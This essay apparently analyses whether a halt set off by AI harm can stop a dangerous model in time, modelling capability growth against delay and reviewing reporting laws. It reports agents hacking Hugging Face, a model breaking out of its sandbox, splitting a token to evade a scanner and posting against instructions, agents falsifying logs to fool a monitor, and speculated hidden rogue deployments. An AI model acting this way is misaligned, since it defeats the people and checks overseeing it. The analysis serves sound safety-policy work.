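If a new frontier model arrives every g months, about A/g successors exist when the halt takes effect. In the hypothetical example near the beginning, a company finished a model every four months and the halt took ten months, so A/g was 2.5. Two successors were finished when the halt took effect, and a third was halfway through training.

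Suppose that the harmful model was at the frontier when its training ended, and call its capability C. By the time the halt takes effect, the best model has a capability of about C + r × A. The critical model has a capability of C + M. The halt comes in time only if the best existing model is still short of the critical one, so C + r × A must be smaller than C + M. C cancels out, which leaves:

M > r × A

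The margin M has to be larger than the frontier's growth during the delay, so the delay has to be shorter than M divided by the growth rate r. If the margin is 10 points on some scale and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the halt has to take effect within about eight and a half months. If the frontier gains 28 points a year, the limit is a little over four months.

This condition does not depend on the number of successors, since one large improvement can reach the critical model where five small ones might fall short. The number still matters in practice, because somebody would have to withdraw each successor.

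Harmful models are often already behind the frontier when the delay begins. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. If one of these open-weight models does the harm, the frontier starts about 8 points ahead, and the condition becomes M > 8 + r × A.

### The delay in index points

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined test score. Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Thirteen models set a record between September 12, 2024 and June 9, 2026, an average of 1.7 months apart. The average is 2.1 months without o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which each beat the previous record by less than half a point.

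At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise about 9 points in eight months (14 × 8/12). That is close to the 8.7-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in the same data (about 8 points in an older version of the index). So if a model like GPT-5 caused the harm and the halt took eight months, the frontier would have reached a model like GPT-5.5 by the time the halt took effect. Companies would have set four or five new records in the meantime.

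The table repeats the calculation for delays of one and fifteen months, and for a frontier that grows twice as fast.

| Total delay | New records | Growth at 14 points a year | Similar distance | Growth at 28 points a year | Similar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 or 1 | 1.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 8 months | 4 or 5 | 9.3 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 18.7 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 |
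| 15 months | 8 or 9 | 17.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 35 | GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol |

The count of new records assumes one every 1.7 months. If faster growth also meant more frequent releases, there would be more of them.

One month of growth is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex runs from 153.7 to 159.7. If a halt took effect within a month, the frontier's score on the index would therefore usually be barely distinguishable from the harmful model's. After fifteen months of growth at double the rate, the gap is about as large as that between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and OpenAI's best public model of July 2026.

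Two of the cases described earlier provide a rough check on the formula. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out Anthropic's first break-in in January 2026, and the public learned of it on September 9. The formula gives about 9 points of growth for that period. Opus 4.6 has 155.0 points, and the best Anthropic model in Epoch AI's data, Fable 5, has 162.5. Actual growth was therefore at least 7.5 points, and probably more, because the data do not include Fable 5.1.

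The formula is less accurate for GPT-4o. It predicts a rise of about 18 points over the fifteen months between the model's release and the Raine lawsuit, but the record rose by 21, from 128.8 to 150. Most of the error comes from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which beat the previous record by more than 6 points in September 2024.

### The delay in task length

Index points have no obvious meaning outside the index, so it is useful to repeat the calculation with a more concrete measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and most of the tasks involve software.

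Time horizons grow exponentially. If the doubling time is d, the horizon multiplies by 2^(A/d) over a delay of A. On METR's first set of tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on METR's January 2026 update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase every year.

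| Total delay | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 1.75 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times as long | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.9 times | 24 times |
| 15 months | 4.4 times | 20 times | 380 times |

Suppose the harmful model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, and this task length doubles every 3.5 months. If a halt took eight months to take effect, the frontier model would by then succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert almost ten hours. After fifteen months, the tasks would take about 39 hours, or a working week.

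The condition for success is the same as before if we measure the margin in doublings of the horizon. If the critical model would need sixteen times the harmful model's horizon, the margin is four doublings. The halt then has to take effect within 28 months at the old pace, or within 14 months at the recent one.

An error in the doubling time matters far more for long delays than for short ones, because halving the doubling time squares the result. The 380 in the table is mostly an illustration of this, not a forecast, and METR would struggle to measure such a horizon anyway. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take. It also reported very wide confidence intervals and results that depended somewhat on the choice of tasks. The problem persisted in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested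 public models for METR and found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were increasingly difficult to measure.

### Growth is not constant

Doubling the growth rate has the same effect on the condition as doubling the delay. A regulator that cut the delay from eight months to four would gain nothing if the growth rate doubled at the same time.

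Growth has already sped up once in Epoch AI's data. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only 6 points a year, so it would have risen 4 points during an eight-month delay instead of 9. In its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike in the work companies have lately trained them for.

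Progress may have accelerated again in 2026. Epoch AI reported in its November newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had scored 174, above the earlier trend. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, also gives 174 as the current record. The trend line from September had projected about 168 for that week, so the score came about five months earlier than projected. But it was just inside the 90% range for the next record, which ran up to about 174. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2, the record rose at about 28 points a year, which is the doubled rate in the table above. This estimate rests on only two models, whose scores may come from different versions of the index.

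The best evidence that the growth rate has doubled comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October with access to data on unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

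METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is very unsure. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may just be the one OpenAI went through earlier.

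The two explanations imply much the same growth rate for a halt today, but different rates for next year. If Anthropic was catching up on a method, growth should stay roughly constant. If its models are speeding up the research, growth may keep rising, even while a halt is being negotiated. In that case, r × A underestimates how far the frontier moves unless r is the average growth rate over the whole delay. For example, if growth rose steadily from 14 to 28 points a year during an eight-month delay, it would average 21 points a year and the frontier would move 14 points.

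Pretraining data show a much larger acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recorded how well OpenAI's base models predict text they were not trained on, in this case OpenAI's own code. Prediction error is usually measured as loss, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, an eight-month delay allows as much pretraining progress as almost five years did at the old rate.

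This factor of seven would be the wrong value for r in the formula, because loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among the things that loss leaves out. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The capability indexes also haven't shown a comparable break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain the mismatch.

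The fast decline in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up that research. A halt that coincided with such a burst would still take effect when the frontier was much further ahead than the long-run average suggests.

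Given this evidence, 14 points a year looks like a low estimate for late 2026. Twice that rate is a reasonable high estimate for Anthropic but probably too high for the industry.

### What the formulas leave out

Capability rises in steps, but the formulas treat it as rising smoothly. Since o1-mini, the average new record has been about 2 points above the last, with individual steps ranging from 0.3 to 6 points. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the delay is one month. The formula predicts growth of 1.2 points, so the halt should take effect in time. But if a company finishes a model 6 points better during that month, the halt comes too late. A halt that takes effect just before a big release does better than the formula predicts. For example, the record stood at 158.6 eight months after GPT-5's release, and GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 161.7 sixteen days later.

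The formula also leaves out any successor still in training. A halt would interrupt that training, but the latest checkpoint may already be more capable than any finished model.

A more basic problem is that the index does not measure danger. Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, scores 162.5. Yet in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as Opus 5. A specific dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, could also grow faster or slower than the overall score.

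Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. The spacing of Epoch AI's scores depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ, so the 9 points between 150 and 159 might be a smaller or larger improvement than the 9 points between 165 and 174. This makes any single number for the margin less meaningful, but a longer delay or faster progress still uses up more of whatever margin there is.

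Public data also miss models that companies have not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one big jump with Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. The internal models in METR's report rule out that reading, but they don't rule out a jump combined with faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well.

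The total delay starts when training ends, but outsiders usually have to count from release, so they underestimate how far the frontier has moved. If a company holds a finished model for fifteen weeks before releasing it, outsiders miss about 4 points of growth at the normal rate and 8 at the doubled rate.

Finally, the formula treats growth as zero once the halt takes effect, which is true only if the halt covers everything. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train. If a halt on pretraining only cut growth from 14 points a year to 7, the frontier would still gain 3.5 points in the first six months.

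## Can a halt set off by harm stop the critical model in time?

A halt comes in time only if the margin between the harmful model and the critical one is larger than the frontier's growth during the delay. Researchers can estimate the growth, but nobody can measure the margin before the critical model exists.

Past incidents show the minimum size of the margin between a harmful model and the critical one. GPT-4o scores about 129 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. As far as anyone knows, no model has been critical yet, so the margin above GPT-4o was at least 45 points. The frontier had risen by 21 points when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so a halt that day would have come too late to stop GPT-5 but in time to stop the critical model. Likewise, the margin was at least 19 points for the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that carried out Anthropic's first break-in in January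 2026. A halt in September would have come too late to stop eight newer Claude models, but still in time to stop the critical model.

A halt triggered by harm will usually come too late to stop the next model, which matters most if that model is the critical one. Past margins don't show how close the critical model is. If the next model to set a record is critical, an incident involving today's best model leaves a margin of only about 2 points, the average step between records.

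### Do weaker models do lesser harm first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for a wide margin in a 2018 essay on "takeoff speeds", meaning how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that very powerful AI will already have transformed the world before incredibly powerful AI arrives. To make this testable, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

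Christiano expected AI's usefulness to improve steadily because companies try to make AI useful. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never built anything like our technology. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He was writing about AI's effect on the world in general, but the argument extends to harm. If he is right, models somewhat weaker than the critical one should do serious damage first.

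Yudkowsky responded to the essay in a 2021 online discussion with Christiano. He agreed that powerful technologies have precursors, but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor had an almost self-sustaining precursor, but only an hour earlier. No attack a tenth as large as those of September 11, 2001 came a year before them and got a tenth of the attention. These cases show that gradual progress in a technology doesn't guarantee a gradual increase in its effects on the world. They don't prove that AI's effects will arrive abruptly, and Yudkowsky did not claim that they do.

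He also argued that an AI's incentives change abruptly once it can hide everything it does. An AI that could conceal 95% of its actions would wait, because it would expect people to catch it, while one that could conceal all of them would act. People would then see no harm from the first and have no chance to respond to the second, even if the two were almost equally capable.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack, told the podcaster Dwarkesh in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that they barely thought about humans. She said the ones involved on July 19 were so conspicuous after taking control of OpenAI's servers that the company's security team noticed quickly. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that understands what it would lose by being caught, which these agents don't seem to have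 considered. Even a more calculating model could misjudge its chances, and the first to act would probably be one that overestimated them, which makes a visible failure more likely.

The incident therefore supports Christiano's point that at least some models do harm before they can hide it, but it doesn't show how long that will remain true. Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He also warned that even a slow takeoff would take only a few years, and that people could easily waste that time unless they prepared.

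Gradual progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply. The post describes an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years. On such a path, many lesser harms would come before the critical model, but there might be only months to respond to each.

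### Gradual release, and models that stay inside

OpenAI bases its policy of iterative deployment, or gradual release, on a similar belief. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a statement in which the company explained that it once expected human-level AI to arrive at a single moment, and withheld its early model GPT-2 for that reason. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. If problems appear while the stakes are low, the delay is shorter and begins with a weaker model.

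On July 20, 2026, the day it linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own tests, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a model that works by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught. Earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its work on a public website, although its instructions were to post only to an internal channel. In another case, when a security scanner blocked it from using a login token, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later.

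OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the rest to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that harm inside a company can surface before release, and so before the first two stages of the delay begin. But the argument for gradual release originally depended on the public finding a model's faults by using it. Here only OpenAI's staff used the model, and the public heard about the failures several weeks after staff had resumed using it. A regulator whose trigger depended on public knowledge could not have acted until then. The post on the public website was an unauthorised action with real effects, so a sufficiently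 strict rule could have treated it as a trigger.

Whatever OpenAI learned from this model also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, nine days before the post came out. The company had found some problems through careful internal use while others were developing in its hacking tests. Internal use shortens the delay only where somebody is watching, as Anthropic's undetected break-ins showed.

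In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi credited OpenAI for withdrawing a model its staff valued, but objected to its method. He argued that a company that keeps fixing the latest visible problem is sitting on a "time bomb", since the fixes may remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* grants that gradual progress lets researchers experiment on weaker systems first, but notes that when every step is small, they may take each one without carefully assessing the risk.

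### Warnings that people ignore or never see

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would use a wide margin even if they had one. In their If Anyone Builds It supplement, written in August 2025, they argue that warnings are unlikely to be clear. In their account, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence tries to escape some small fraction of the time in a contrived experiment, rather than destroying a tenth of the planet. People find reasons not to worry, and they treat a slightly better attempt the next year as old news. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the world's response to the warnings so far as "a collective shrug".

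They also think companies cannot learn the right lesson from a failure. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace its probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI companies do not understand their models this well, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. If that is right, even a timely halt might achieve little, because the company would restart training without finding the cause. Anthropic worked on its break-ins for six weeks and reached a much better diagnosis than its first one, but still did not find a single cause.

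The shrug describes 2026 less well. Platformer found few people ready to face the implications in the week after OpenAI's disclosure, but by September, according to *AI 185 preference cascade*, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI commits to advocating international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. One writer, who had expected society to react eventually, suggested in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* that the attack might be the jolt society needed.

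This reaction does not settle the argument. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the hack was new, so the severity of an incident may not explain why people respond to it. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic also contributed a good deal to the September reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that a minor disaster could lead to a ban if people in government were already prepared to push for one. They expected such preparation to matter more than the size of the disaster.

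Preparation also affects the length of the delay. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, countries agreed on two treaties about warning and assisting one another, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to draft them. The treaties did not require anyone to shut down a reactor. No comparable agency exists to order or enforce a halt on AI development, and at 14 points a year, the AI frontier would gain about 6 points in five months.

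Cotra worries that there may be no visible harm to respond to. She told Dwarkesh that the Hugging Face attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control, because the agents were capable enough to do something alarming but didn't try to hide it from people.

Within four hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. The research paper about the test led them to expect that an AI would check their logs for cheating, so they tried hard to hide it. At least 96 of the transcripts Cotra's team studied contained false records, in which the log showed one command while the agent ran another. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the AI check. Cotra thinks the agents would probably have put similar effort into deceiving people if the paper had described human reviewers.

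A more careful group of agents might set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, take some of its computing power and corrupt the training data of later models. No outside victim would notice. If somebody investigated, the agents might already have altered the logs. In July, investigators could see agents planning their false records because the agents wrote the plans down, but future models might no longer reason in readable English.

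If nobody discovers the harm, the delay is infinite and no margin is wide enough to meet the condition for success. Cotra's argument therefore works even if Christiano is right that progress is gradual, as long as models become good at hiding harm before one of them becomes critical.

She thought it quite likely that agents would be able to set up such a deployment within six months, if they couldn't already, unless security improved dramatically. Six months is long enough for a halt like OpenAI's, which came two weeks after the first harm at Hugging Face, but not for one triggered by public news of Anthropic's January break-in. A hidden deployment is only the first step in her scenario, and people might still find it and shut it down. But once one exists, people may no longer be able to rely on harm to set off a halt.

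Cotra's forecast is uncertain and depends partly on what companies do. They can improve their monitoring, keep logs where agents cannot reach them and give outsiders more access. Cotra favours all three measures but doesn't think they are sufficient. Visible failures have so far been common and often clumsy, which counts against her pessimism. But companies are removing the clumsy failures through training, and may be left with the ones they can't see.

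### Locking away a finished model

The condition for success is too strict in assuming that a halt fails once the critical model has been trained. A trained model is a set of files, and a developer that holds every copy can stop running it. According to reporters' notes that Zvi reproduces in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman said in Washington that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model. Dwarkesh understood that OpenAI had encrypted it, and that neither the company's researchers nor the outside investigators could use it.

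If a halt covers finished models, the deadline moves from the end of the critical model's training to its first irreversible act. This could add weeks or months, but only if the halt also covers internal use. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before selected partners did. If the model's danger had been misuse by outsiders, a halt during those weeks would have been early enough. If a model could corrupt its own developer's systems, the extra time might be only the 24 hours for which Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its staff. There might be no extra time, because models already act on real computers during training.

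Locking a model away does not recover copies that someone has downloaded or stolen. The company must also find every version, which took OpenAI nine days after it linked the attack to its tests. Cotra objects for a different reason, which is that she considers the rogue model a very useful scientific specimen. Without access to it, her team could not run experiments to find out whether the impossible tasks or the hacking had caused the behaviour. She would rather researchers studied such models under much tighter security. She also warns that if companies shelve only the models they catch misbehaving, they may end up selecting training methods that produce models whose misbehaviour they don't catch.

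Another limit is that restricting one model can leave the total computing power used for training almost unchanged. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, tracks the computing power the company gave to reinforcement learning during its two slowdowns. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service on which this training ran, and the computing power in use fell sharply. On August 7, it restricted only Astra. In the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise made up for about 85% of the fall, so total use hardly changed.

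A halt on one model may therefore speed up work on others. OpenAI called computing power "valuable and flexible" and suggested that discussions of pacing should consider where it goes. Some of the other models may have been harmless, and the company probably preferred using its chips to leaving them idle. But if one of those models is the critical successor, halting the model that did the harm gains little time.

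### AI research during the delay

The harmful model, or others like it, may also be helping to build its successors while investigators are still working out what happened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that AI agents did less work than the company's research staff before June, but by mid-August were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day the staff worked. By then the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and in October $2,400 worth.

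The agents are also succeeding more often. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, emphasised how uneven the results were. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

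These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If Claude's 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller, because researchers still have to wait for chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. People still did nearly all the high-level planning in August, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

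The work agents do well is still work that a company needs during a training run. If agents can monitor the run and fix routine faults, researchers have more time for the next model. An incident interrupts this work only if it triggers a halt that covers internal use. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that the company published its September figures.

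A halt also cannot take back what a model has already discovered. The work that OpenAI's long-running model posted without permission was an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It contained a better way of adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. When another company tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the contest, Claude also used the method and credited OpenAI's model. A competitor's model thus picked up a research result from the same incident that a halt would have responded to.

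### Gradual growth, accelerating growth and a sudden jump

Suppose the harmful model is at the frontier and the critical model is 15 points above it. In the table, gradual growth means a steady 14 points a year. Accelerating growth starts at that rate, but the rate rises by the same amount each month, doubling after eight months. In a sudden jump, a single new model crosses the whole margin.

| Total delay | Gradual growth | Accelerating growth | Sudden jump |
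|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | In time, with 13.8 points to spare | In time, with 13.8 points to spare | In time only if the jump comes later |
| 8 months | In time, with 5.7 points to spare | In time, with 1 point to spare | In time only if the jump comes later |
| 15 months | Too late by 2.5 points | Too late by 19 points | In time only if the jump comes later and steady growth has not already closed the gap |

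Halts set off by harm work best with gradual growth, because each lesser harm is another opportunity to stop. The halt then has almost 13 months to take effect. A halt that took effect after eight months would stop the critical model, but not the four or five record-setting models that companies had finished in the meantime. A halt as slow as the one that might have followed the Raine lawsuit would come too late to stop the critical model even with gradual growth.

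Accelerating growth cuts the time available to about eight and a half months, though at first the difference from gradual growth is too small to notice. An eight-month delay, which was comfortable under gradual growth, leaves only about two weeks, and a regulator who waited for a second incident would probably be too late. If a halt stopped new training but let companies keep using their best models for research, part of the acceleration would continue.

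If capabilities jump suddenly, the timing of the delay matters more than its length. No single release since September 2024 has raised the record score by close to 15 points, but an ability such as reliable concealment could appear in a model that scored only slightly higher overall than the one before it.

One reason some people prefer not to halt early is that chips and ideas can accumulate while training is stopped, making a jump in capabilities more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which tries to state the best version of the case, argues that time is more valuable while AI is advancing through its most important stage than before it. Whether a halt set off by harm comes when time is most valuable depends partly on when the harm happens, which nobody controls.

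A halt set off by an earlier model's harm can still help after the jump has happened, provided the company locks the critical model away before it does anything irreversible. But if the critical model is also the first to do serious harm, the margin is zero, and something other than harm would have to set off the halt.

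## Do reporting laws bring incidents to light soon enough?

A government cannot respond to an incident that only the company knows about. SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all set deadlines for companies to report incidents to an authority. The deadlines limit only how long a company can keep a known incident to itself, and nearly all of the delay in the case of Anthropic's break-ins came from the time it took to notice them.

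### When each clock starts

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

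New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses imminent danger. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has.

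Anthropic knew on July 24 what its models had done in three of the break-ins, but it did not call them an alignment failure until August 31. If a law covers only incidents in which a model is out of control, a company could argue that it discovered the incident on the later date. Those dates are 38 days apart, more than twice California's deadline. The words "reasonably believe" in New York's law make that argument harder.

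The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The count starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report doesn't need to explain the root cause, so a company can't delay it while it investigates.

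| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines or reasonably believes that it occurred | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
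| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Internal use and testing | Covered, except deception in tests designed to elicit it | Same as California | Covered by the Code, but lawyers dispute the Act's reach |
| Power to halt after an incident | None | None | Can recall a model from the market |

California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. It also bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

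The European Commission has more power. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But a recall only takes a model off the market, and the company can go on training its successor.

The public also may not learn of incidents that are reported to an authority. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California must publish an annual summary without company names, and the first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later. Neither law would do much to support a halt that depended on public pressure.

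### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. Three of the four kinds require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

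Gomez and colleagues argue that rules that require confirmed harm will miss dangerous events. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or discover that its weights have been stolen, but never see the harm that follows elsewhere, so the reporting deadline might never begin. They would require an immediate report when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the effect. The World Health Organization already takes this approach to smallpox, requiring countries to report even a single case.

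They also criticise laws that assess each incident alone. EU rules for financial companies instead count computer failures with the same root cause together, so a group of small failures can reach a reporting threshold before any one of them does. The early signs at OpenAI in May and June each involved little damage, but a regulator who saw them together might have worried before the attack on Hugging Face.

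The EU's Code covers more, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. But the law firm Latham & Watkins observes in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, which gives companies some leeway.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is also slower for near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. After a near miss, a company may have to update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies a model's risks to the Commission's AI Office. It should do so within a "reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to share the update.

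Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. California only encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models. A company that trains efficiently could build a leading model below this limit and not have to report incidents with it to the state. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition.

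### Two incidents under the three deadlines

The table illustrates how the deadlines would apply to Anthropic's January break-in and the attack on Hugging Face. It is not a legal finding. It assumes that both incidents qualify, that the models were above the computing limit and that the RAISE Act was already in force, which it wasn't. Anthropic has not said exactly when it identified the January break-in, so the table uses August 31.

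| Event in 2026 | Anthropic's January break-in | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First harm | January | July 11 |
| Company links its model to the harm | August 31 (assumed) | July 20 |
| New York deadline (72 hours) | September 3 | July 23 |
| EU deadline for a cybersecurity breach (5 days) | September 5 | July 25 |
| California deadline (15 days) | September 15 | August 4 |
| Company tells the public | September 9 | July 21 |

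Even if the January break-in happened on the last day of the month, 212 days passed before any of these reporting deadlines began to run. Replacing California's deadline with New York's would have saved 12 days. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier gains about 8 points in 212 days and less than half a point in 12 days.

The deadline matters more when discovery is quick. For the Hugging Face attack, the state would have been informed within 12 days of the first harm under New York's rule, and within 24 under California's. But OpenAI told the public one day after it made the connection, so none of the three rules would have sped up the news.

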